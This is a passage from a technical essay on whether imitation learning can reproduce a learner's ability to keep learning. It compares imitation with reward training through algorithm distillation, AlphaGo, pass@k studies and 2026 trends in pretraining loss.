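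The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, an assumption the researchers call infeasible in many settings. Someone has to choose α well without knowing *w*. The world must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator must remain available to answer questions. Because it relies on those answers, the method, like DAgger, falls just outside imitation alone.

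The imitator did much better in a small simulation than its guarantee would suggest. It recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the human travel agent it copied. A client would leave once the recommendations clearly departed from that agent's pattern. In 20 runs, the imitator asked for help with an average of about 487 of about 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. However, the true model was included among the candidates by design. Larger problems would need approximations that nobody has yet tested.

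## Whether copying a learner reproduces its ability to learn

People often start a long project without knowing enough to finish it. A founder may learn accounting only after the company has customers, and a mathematician may spend years developing the concepts that a proof turns out to need. An agent that copied such people faithfully would have to keep learning as they do. Researchers call this continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill after the original training ends.

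In a March 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that imitation can't give today's networks the ability to learn, even if they train on complete recordings of a learner at work. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are weak or that they could never become superhuman.

### The argument from frozen weights

Byrnes first distinguishes knowledge from stored information. A deep Q-network is a reinforcement learning program that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and keeps adjusting its weights so the estimates match what happens. It can start from random weights and become good at an Atari game without seeing anyone play well. Each improvement builds on earlier ones. A filing system doesn't improve this way, and no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into the expert they might become after 20 years of work.

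In Byrnes's example, a transformer has learned from recordings of a deep Q-network that improved at the game *Breakout* over a million steps. The transformer's own weights are now frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of the Q-network's weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input.

Each of those changes depends on the result of the one before. Byrnes therefore holds that the only practical way to find their end result is to run the same learning algorithm. The learning would then come from that algorithm rather than from imitation.

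Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation would not face this difficulty, because it could find the Q-network's learning rule and run it. The recordings contain the information needed, so the obstacle is what feasible networks can compute.

The argument also allows for small amounts of learning. Byrnes expects a language model to imitate a person well both before and after a month of studying introductory category theory, because its training text already covers the subject. But the model would fail to imitate the process of learning a field that its training text never mentioned.

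### What a frozen network can learn from its input

Through in-context learning, a network can improve at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For simple problems, this can exactly match training steps of gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step.

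Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. A one-weight model predicts *wx*. If *w* starts at zero, one training step of size η on half the squared error changes it to η Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the new prediction is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

An attention layer can compute this sum directly by comparing the new *x* with each earlier one and adding up the matching *y* values, weighted by those comparisons. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new *x* of 3, the prediction after one step is 3. A second step would give 4.5 and a third 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6.

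Each further step needs the result of the one before, so it takes another layer. At one step per layer, a 100-layer network could cover only 100 of the Q-network's million updates. The comparison is rough because some problems have shortcuts, including this one, which a formula solves immediately.

*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that a transformer can also implement several methods for learning from rewards through in-context learning, without changing its weights. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess about each option's value from its current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest guessed value.

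These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained by supervised learning on slot-machine games. In theory, one standard kind of training, done perfectly, would produce Thompson sampling, and the trained networks often scored almost as well as that method. But rearranging the evidence without changing its meaning, which would not affect Thompson sampling, systematically shifted the networks' choices. Making the networks ignore the order of past results didn't fix this. An imitator can apparently nearly match a learner's scores without learning the same way.

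### The linear algebra test

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text, trains the model, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books leave open or develop the subject further, but nobody has run the experiment.

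The prediction depends on serial depth, the number of steps a network can take one after another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the transformer has to work out such concepts in successive layers. If each new concept took ten layers, an 80-layer network could work out a chain of at most eight, however long the textbook was.

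The frozen network processes every page with the same weights, whereas a person who studies the same books for weeks reads each page with a brain that earlier pages have changed.

One commenter on the essay replied that a network can get around this limit by writing. A result from the last layer can't return directly to the first, but the network can put it into words, which the first layer then receives as input. Over 1,000 tokens, an 80-layer network could in principle carry out 80,000 steps in sequence. Written searches helped with the planning puzzles for the same reason. The commenter suggested that a model might write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could quickly use a new concept whenever it needed to.

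Byrnes answered that such a note is no different from another page of the textbook, because the network would process it with the same weights it had when it could not understand the book. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a network within one pass. Another participant added that writing loses information, because each token reduces a rich internal state to one item from a fixed vocabulary.

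This answer no longer follows from serial depth alone, because Byrnes accepts that a model could simulate any computer by writing out its steps, as a clerk could follow a program without understanding it. The answer now depends on a prediction that a frozen network can't turn its own notes into concepts it uses fluently. That is plausible, but the thought experiment only restates the prediction, and testing it would require training the model.

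Byrnes and the commenter partly agree about imitation. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this kind of learning and was unsure that next-token prediction would ever teach it. The commenter mainly put hope in reinforcement learning, which could reward a model for writing notes that later prove useful. Byrnes thinks the limit would apply to reinforcement learning too.

### Larger memories and smaller demands

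Other commenters pointed out that the depth limit applies to transformers. A recurrent network updates a state at each step and carries it to the next. A state of a billion numbers could in principle store another learner's billion weights, and the network's ordinary operation could imitate that learner's weight updates. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist but expected it to be impossible to train in practice and to need far too much computation to run.

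Small recurrent systems do learn for longer than the recordings they were trained on. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) trained transformers to imitate UCB, a method that scores each slot-machine arm by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the arm has rarely been tried, and picks the arm with the highest score. In the recordings, 50 useless steps interrupted the game halfway through. One transformer kept a compressed memory, which it updated as old experience dropped out of its input. When the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, this transformer still matched UCB, while an ordinary transformer with a long input did much worse.

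That counts against any claim that imitators can only reproduce learning of the length they were shown. But UCB stores only a count and an average for each arm, or 20 numbers for ten arms. A deep Q-network must update a vast number of weights, so this is weak evidence about whether imitators can copy learners of that kind.

A third reply was that useful research may not need much new conceptual learning, because fields such as statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and many improvements to AI need only small additions to them. Byrnes made a similar point about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He said that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could probably do them without learning anything new.

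This reply doesn't refute the argument but makes it less important, because an imitator that can't learn a new field may still finish long projects in fields it already knows.

### Copying an algorithm while it learns

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes algorithm distillation, the best-known attempt to imitate a learner. The researchers trained reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks and recorded each program's observations, actions and rewards, from its first unskilled attempts to its last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of this history covering several attempts. Because the programs kept improving, the transformer had to predict slightly better behaviour than the behaviour it was given.

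The student is trained with an ordinary behaviour cloning loss. Rewards appear in its input, but nothing in its training favours actions that earned higher rewards.

In the Dark Room task, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine grid and knows only its own position. The goal stays in the same place across attempts. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. The student's weights were frozen and its history started empty. On combinations it had never seen, it started badly and became nearly perfect over repeated attempts. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this pattern in-context improvement and treats it as a key property of the field.

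A network trained in the same way but only on recordings of skilled play mostly failed to explore. The student needed a history of two to four attempts to become nearly optimal. It also needed variety in its training. With 18 or fewer training combinations of key and door, it didn't improve at all on new ones, and it did best with 1,212 or more.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a student could do well with the rule "if an earlier attempt earned a reward, go back to that place, and otherwise wander". That rule is no use for most other problems. It also explains why recordings of skilled play weren't enough. Every attempt in them succeeds, so they never show what to do after a failure.

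Laskin and colleagues' slot-machine test rules out the simplest form of this objection, that the student only memorised which arms usually pay. The good arm was nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in testing, but the student still did almost as well as UCB, the algorithm it had copied. It had therefore learned to respond to rewards. But returning to an arm that has just paid is also a simple rule, so the test can't show that the student copied a general ability to learn.

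The student also learned in fewer attempts than its teacher, which Laskin and colleagues present as evidence of a better learning algorithm. Byrnes compares this to someone who watches a friend spend an hour and 20 attempts on a video-game boss, mostly looking for its weak point, and then beats it on their own second try. The viewer has learned how to beat the boss but may have learned nothing about how to learn. In one of Laskin and colleagues' tests, the student's speed came partly from the recordings, which included only every tenth attempt and so fit 2,000 attempts' worth of progress into 200. The teachers still finished slightly ahead.

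### Tests that could tell the two apart

Byrnes suggests stopping the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving. A student that has copied the teacher's way of learning should keep improving past the last recorded level, while one that has copied only the teacher's strategies should stop there.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, came close to this test. They made recordings that looked like learning without using a learning algorithm. They took a program that already knew where the goal was, made it act at random, and gradually reduced the randomness. In one experiment, they stopped when the program had reached only 40% or 50% of the best possible score. The table compares the best behaviour in those recordings with what the student achieved on new tasks.

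| Task | Best in recordings | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key and door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze (3D) | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The student clearly beat everything it had copied, but it didn't have to invent a strategy. The demonstrator was heading for the goal but kept making random moves, so a student that returns to a rewarded place without them will score higher. The chess networks outperformed the players they copied in a similar way, by leaving out their blunders. The result also weakens the original interpretation of algorithm distillation, because no learner produced these recordings. A student can therefore improve with practice without having copied a learning algorithm.

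Byrnes had found no experiment in which a student discovered a clever strategy that its teacher never used. One commenter offered a 2023 paper by Louis Kirsch and colleagues as a counterexample, then agreed that its graph might show only part of what the student had learned from. Another pointed to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with a design better suited to long histories. Byrnes replied that none of the learning curves in its opening figure shows a student doing better than the teaching examples it could see.

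Students also tend to copy their teachers' faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out that many teachers are designed to change their behaviour slowly to keep training stable, and that students inherit this slowness even though they learn without updating their weights. To address this, the paper has the student also learn how the world responds to actions and plan with that knowledge, which goes beyond copying the teacher's choices. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), students trained on recordings of unchanging tasks may learn to keep repeating whatever worked before, while recordings in which the task changes may teach them to adapt.

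Nikulin and colleagues used tasks that vary in more than the position of a goal. They recorded learners on almost 29,000 small grid-world tasks with different goals and hidden rules, such as a rule that replaces two objects with a new one when they touch. In preliminary experiments, standard methods, including algorithm distillation, struggled on new tasks. Collecting the recordings took 50,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, which helps to explain why there are few larger experiments.

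*ICR-RL* (2025) went further by training a transformer, OmniRL, on histories from a very large number of randomly generated worlds, each with its own rules and rewards. OmniRL adapts to new worlds from its input alone, but only where states and actions come from a fixed list. A commenter who offered it to Byrnes as a counterexample acknowledged that it did no better than good reinforcement learning agents trained on each task separately.

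*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison between familiar and new rules, using a frozen network that predicts what each action will do in a small grid world. The network had trained on worlds with one special mechanism each. In worlds that combined two of these mechanisms, its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256 recorded steps in its input. The researchers then added a kind of gate that was absent from its training and blocked sideways movement. More examples improved the network's overall accuracy but reduced it in the cases where the gate should have stopped something, because the network often predicted movement straight through.

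Byrnes would expect this pattern, in which the input helps the network recombine known rules but not learn a new one. But the result comes from one small network and one rule, and a larger network trained on more kinds of rules might do better. Results from large language models don't settle the question either. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that most of this research uses small networks trained from scratch, and that language models were still worse than standard algorithms at slot-machine games, often even with special help.

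### Imitators whose weights keep changing

Byrnes's argument is about a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Developers can instead add a program that keeps training the network, for example by fine-tuning a language model every night on notes from the day's work. The whole system might then learn continually, but Byrnes would credit the added program for this, since it decides what to learn from and changes the weights.

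Such a system still learns by imitation alone if its new examples are fresh recordings of people, but then it has to wait for people to make the discoveries. If it trains on its own attempts, it is no longer learning only by imitation. Byrnes doubts that language models could get useful new concepts into their weights by training on their own output, but set that question aside in the essay.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, built something in between, a network that rewrites its own weights as it processes its input. At each step *t*, it computes a pattern *k*, the value *v* that it should now associate with that pattern, and a learning rate η. If *v̄* is the value its weight matrix *W* currently gives, the update is

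$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes k_t$$

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list of numbers by every entry of the other. If the current value is 0.2, the new one is 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.5, the stored value moves about halfway, to 0.45 (for a pattern of length one).

Ordinary training sets only the network's starting weights, which determine all later changes. Irie and colleagues trained the network on sequences of image-labelling tasks, with a loss that counted its errors on earlier tasks as well as the latest one. The network learned an updating rule that, on a standard test with handwritten digits, beat hand-designed methods that also don't store old examples for review. When the loss left out earlier tasks, the network forgot the first task while learning the second.

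This network learned from labelled pictures, not by imitating another learner. But it shows that ordinary training on examples can produce a rule for continual learning when the network can change its own weights. The tasks were short and simple, however, and Irie and colleagues report that the method still has limitations compared with systems built on large pretrained models.

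## What changes when a reward is added

To test whether a weakness comes from imitation, researchers can train an imitator further with a reward and see whether the weakness goes away. If it remains, imitation is probably not the cause. If it goes away, the reward may not be the only reason, because reward training usually also adds computation and new examples, and sometimes search. Comparisons are cleanest in games, where a program can score every result.

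### Go and StarCraft

In 2016, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described the first version of AlphaGo. They trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million Go positions, and it predicted correctly in 57% of new positions. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to make the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The reward-trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original without looking ahead.

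The two networks had the same design, so size doesn't explain why the imitator was weaker. With different weights it could have played much better, but training it to predict human moves did not produce those weights.

The full AlphaGo program explored many continuations before each move, using a network to select which moves to explore. The imitator, however, worked better for this than the reward-trained network. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. Reward training did help with a second network, which estimated who was winning and worked better when it learned from the reward-trained player's games.

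AlphaGo Zero, which the same group described in 2017, began with random play and learned from no human games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The imitation loss doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does, so a network can predict human moves better and still play worse.

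AlphaGo Zero's training still involved copying. At each position, the program searched ahead, and the network learned to predict both the eventual winner and the move the search ranked highest. Because the search played better than the network alone, each round of training copied a slightly stronger player. The network learned by ordinary prediction, and the improvement came from the search and the game results.

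DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, allows a similar comparison. In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported ratings for an early version trained on records of human games and for the final version, which was trained further with a reward for winning.

| Version | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 3,699 | 84% |
| Final, playing Zerg | 5,835 | 99.8% |
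| Final, playing Terran | 6,048 | 99.8% |
| Final, playing Protoss | 6,275 | 99.8% |

The early version learned from 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, and its own rating was only about 200 points above the weakest of them. It then trained further on games that top players had won. Choosing games by their result makes light use of a reward, so even this version is not quite pure imitation.

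### Learning from examples and learning from results

For language models, the usual comparison is between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible scores, including whether an answer is correct, what share of tests a piece of code passes and whether a proof is valid.

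If *y* is an answer drawn from the model's policy π, and *R*(*y*) is its score, the training program changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where ∇ log π(*y*) is the change that would make *y* more likely and *b* is a baseline, often the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of change, but on a recorded answer and always with a positive weight.

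Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets two answers right, with each right answer scoring 1 and each wrong one 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each right answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. The model learns from its own mistakes, which it can't do from recordings of other people's answers. But if all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight.

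Some scoring methods make this problem worse. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one, VeriFree, which rewards a model's reasoning according to the probability of reaching a reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing. Using the logarithm of the probability instead lets the model learn before it has succeeded, because this adds an imitation term much like supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer.

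### Whether reward training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reward training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They often test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

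$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Reward training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model scores 1% on average and the reward-trained model 45%. With 256 attempts at each, where one success is enough to solve a problem, the base model scores 92% and the reward-trained model 50%.

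Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models did better than their base models when both had one or a few attempts, but worse when both had many. The base models could already generate the reasoning that the reward-trained models produced. The researchers concluded that the base model set the limit on what its reward-trained version could do.

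In these experiments, models could learn new patterns of reasoning through distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Reward training, by contrast, did not extend what the models could do. But the strongest teachers had themselves been trained with rewards, so imitation may only have passed on reasoning that came from reward training.

Lucky guesses complicate the evidence. The answer to every AIME competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

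How much it matters that a base model could already generate a solution also depends on how likely the model was to generate it. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including proofs nobody has thought of.

The mathematics of reward training shows why. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, π<sub>0</sub>. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

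$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a β of 0.05, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. In theory, this would raise a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. But a program that makes eight attempts per round would need about 125,000 rounds to produce its first success, so a real training run may never produce one.

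One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they studied hadn't trained for long enough. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for more than 2,000 steps, on subjects that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. This is good evidence that long reward training can add new abilities. But the starting model had already imitated a reward-trained model, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

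Microsoft AI (2026) also reports that its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, improved steadily over many thousands of training steps. This makes it less likely that gains from reward training stop early, but we can't tell from rising scores alone whether the model learned to solve new problems.

### A few decisions that matter

If reward training only made a model's likely answers more likely, changing how a base model's answers are sampled should achieve the same result. Karan and Du's sampling method nearly matched reward training on 500 competition problems. But in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the method brought no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems, while reward training nearly doubled the score.

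To find out where that gain came from, Zhang and colleagues ran a base model and its reward-trained version side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the reward-trained model's token instead. This happened for about 4% of the tokens. The table shows the average share of 120 AIME problems solved in a single attempt.

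| How the answer was written | Solved |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same, with the base model's top choice where the two differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the reward-trained model's choice where they differed | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

Changing 4% of the tokens produced about 90% of the gain from reward training. The base model could carry out most of the reasoning, but it often chose the wrong option at a few important points. Always choosing its most probable option at those points didn't help much, so it needed to learn which option was better. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which reward-trained models use when they reconsider, didn't reproduce the gain either.

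A single token can change everything the model writes after it. With the borrowed tokens, the base model's answers grew from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens on average, almost as long as the reward-trained model's. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation used on each problem.

Another reason for caution is that the base model had apparently been trained on reasoning in the reward-trained model's style before it received any reward. The reward-trained model usually begins with "Alright", and Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces this cue to the base model's training data. If the text in that style came from other reward-trained models, the experiment understates what rewards contributed overall.

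These results rule out the simplest form of the claim that reward training only sharpens a base model's preferences, at least for the models tested. They fit a weaker form, in which the base model already has most of the required skills and reward training teaches it when to use them. The reward-trained model also solved more problems when both models had 16 attempts at each one, 40% compared with the base model's 30%.

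The reward-trained model had still lost some variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. AlphaGo's designers had observed something similar ten years earlier, when the network trained by imitation suggested a more useful range of moves than the stronger network trained with a reward.

### Why checking an answer can be easier than producing it

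Verifying a completed Sudoku takes only 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, but solving the puzzle can take a long search. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that such gaps between the difficulty of checking a solution and of finding one explain much of the advantage of reward training.

Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train a language model to score well with the reward model. This two-stage method usually gives better results than training the language model directly on the preferences. The result is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the language model's own attempts add any information about people's preferences beyond what was in the data, so direct training should work at least as well.

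Their explanation is that a rule for judging answers can be much simpler than a rule for writing them, so a program can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that the simple rule would rate highly. In the guarantees for cloning described earlier, the number of recordings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If there were 10<sup>100</sup> candidate policies but only 1,000 candidate rules for judging them, the logarithms would be about 230 and 7. Learning the judging rule could then take roughly a thirtieth of the data, and the remaining work would be computation.

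If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing an answer is as easy as judging it. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts. When the summaries were limited to two words, training on the model's own attempts no longer did better than training directly on the preferences.

On this account, imitation falls short because of the search it would require. An imitator with unlimited computation could consider only the policies that some simple judge would rate highly, without needing a reward. Real training programs can't do this efficiently, so they learn the judge first and then use trial and error to find policies it rates highly.

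The account also suggests that rewards should help most where results can be checked reliably. A proof checker is exact and doesn't have to be trained, but nobody has a reliable program for judging whether a poem is original. Reward training based on poor judgments may make a model worse, as it did when it made language models' poems less varied.

### Learning from experience and from people

Silver and Sutton argue that the best sources of human data are running out, and that the most valuable discoveries are beyond what people understand, so no recording contains them. Partly for these reasons, they want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world. Someone who eats a cake, for example, can report whether it tasted good, while someone who only reads the recipe may reject it because it looks strange.

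AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people. It then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning, whereas an agent trained only by imitation would have had only the human proofs to learn from.

But those human proofs gave AlphaProof a starting point. If a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens wrote at random, it would produce any particular proof of 100 tokens about once in 10<sup>470</sup> attempts. Even if a theorem had billions of valid proofs, the model would almost certainly never find one, so the reward would have nothing to reinforce. Reward training had the same difficulty in Minecraft, where it achieved almost nothing without imitation. AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at every step, and its reward training kept penalising it for moving too far from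 the version trained to imitate humans.

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human data because Go is unusual in giving even an untrained program a useful reward signal. A player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, and when a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, however badly both play. In theorem proving, an untrained program gets no such signal because all its attempts fail.

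Rewards also provide little information for the computation they require. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, and the reward-trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote about 6,500 tokens for each reward. In next-token prediction, the model gets a correction on every token. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes this argument about today's largest models, while accepting that reward training has greatly improved their reasoning.

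Rewards and recordings are not interchangeable sources of information, though. A single verdict on a new proof can supply information that no recording contains, and millions of tokens of ordinary text may repeat what a model has already learned. The argument explains why developers start with imitation, but it doesn't show that imitation could replace the reward.

### Better prediction in 2026

Imitation itself is still improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the prediction loss of OpenAI's base models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

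The published measure is the behaviour cloning loss averaged over tokens, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Because the probabilities multiply across tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 1,000-token text about 10<sup>65</sup> times as probable.

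*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. The estimated speed-up depends on how one fits the trend, and METR has since put it at between four and ten times.

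OpenAI measures this loss before any reward training, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on that later stage. The improvement is therefore direct evidence of better next-token prediction, but weaker evidence of better imitation of people, because reward-trained models may have written some of the training text.

The sudden acceleration may partly reflect earlier difficulties at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the company spent two years failing to scale up its base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the new rate includes some catching up and may not last.

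Anthropic's models show a similar but less abrupt change. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a loss of 0.279 for three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for one from April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so their numbers can't be compared, but the loss is falling for both companies' models.

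### How much of recent progress comes from prediction

The same figures allow a rough comparison between better imitation and later training. Kaplan's analysis compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
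| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, and SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that they share a base model. o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and they scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than all three but scored below o1 and o3, much as in Go, where the best predictor also wasn't the best player.

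This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning and used more computation on each answer. On a fourth measure, based on programming tasks where models had only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration.

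Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much better prediction contributed to progress in 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equally good base models, the capability score rose by 6.9 points for each year later a model was released. The best public models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than a lower prediction loss (margin of error 35% to 75%).

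That other half also includes supervised fine-tuning and imitation of stronger models, so it is an upper estimate of what rewards contributed directly. Ivanov got much the same result when measuring prediction on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code as test data is less likely to explain the whole trend. However, Ivanov doubts that findings about public models necessarily apply to the leading private ones.

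Prediction improved faster in 2026, but capability scores did not speed up as clearly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and getting better at this can raise test scores while the prediction loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from longer reasoning and its recent ones from better prediction, scores could rise steadily while the source of the progress changed.

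### What the discoveries of 2026 show

AI systems made major mathematical discoveries in 2026, including the result on gaps between prime numbers mentioned at the start. In December, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. These results show that a system that starts by copying human text can go beyond what people know.

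The proofs found by OpenAI's leading models don't show that imitation alone can produce mathematical discoveries, because those models also train on rewards. They also don't show that the rewards supplied the new ideas. A mathematical discovery needs only one successful attempt, and a proof checker can pick it out from any number of failures. Yue and colleagues found that base models perform best under these conditions. A base model with the same checker and enough attempts might find some of the same proofs, but if its chance of success were one in 10<sup>20</sup>, the search would take too long to be practical.

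The timing suggests that better imitation mattered. OpenAI's o3 had extensive reward training, but its base model had a loss of about 0.90, and reward training on the older base models had not been enough to produce the groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI dates that work to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But OpenAI's reward training and use of computation also changed during those years, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the improvement came from the better predictor.
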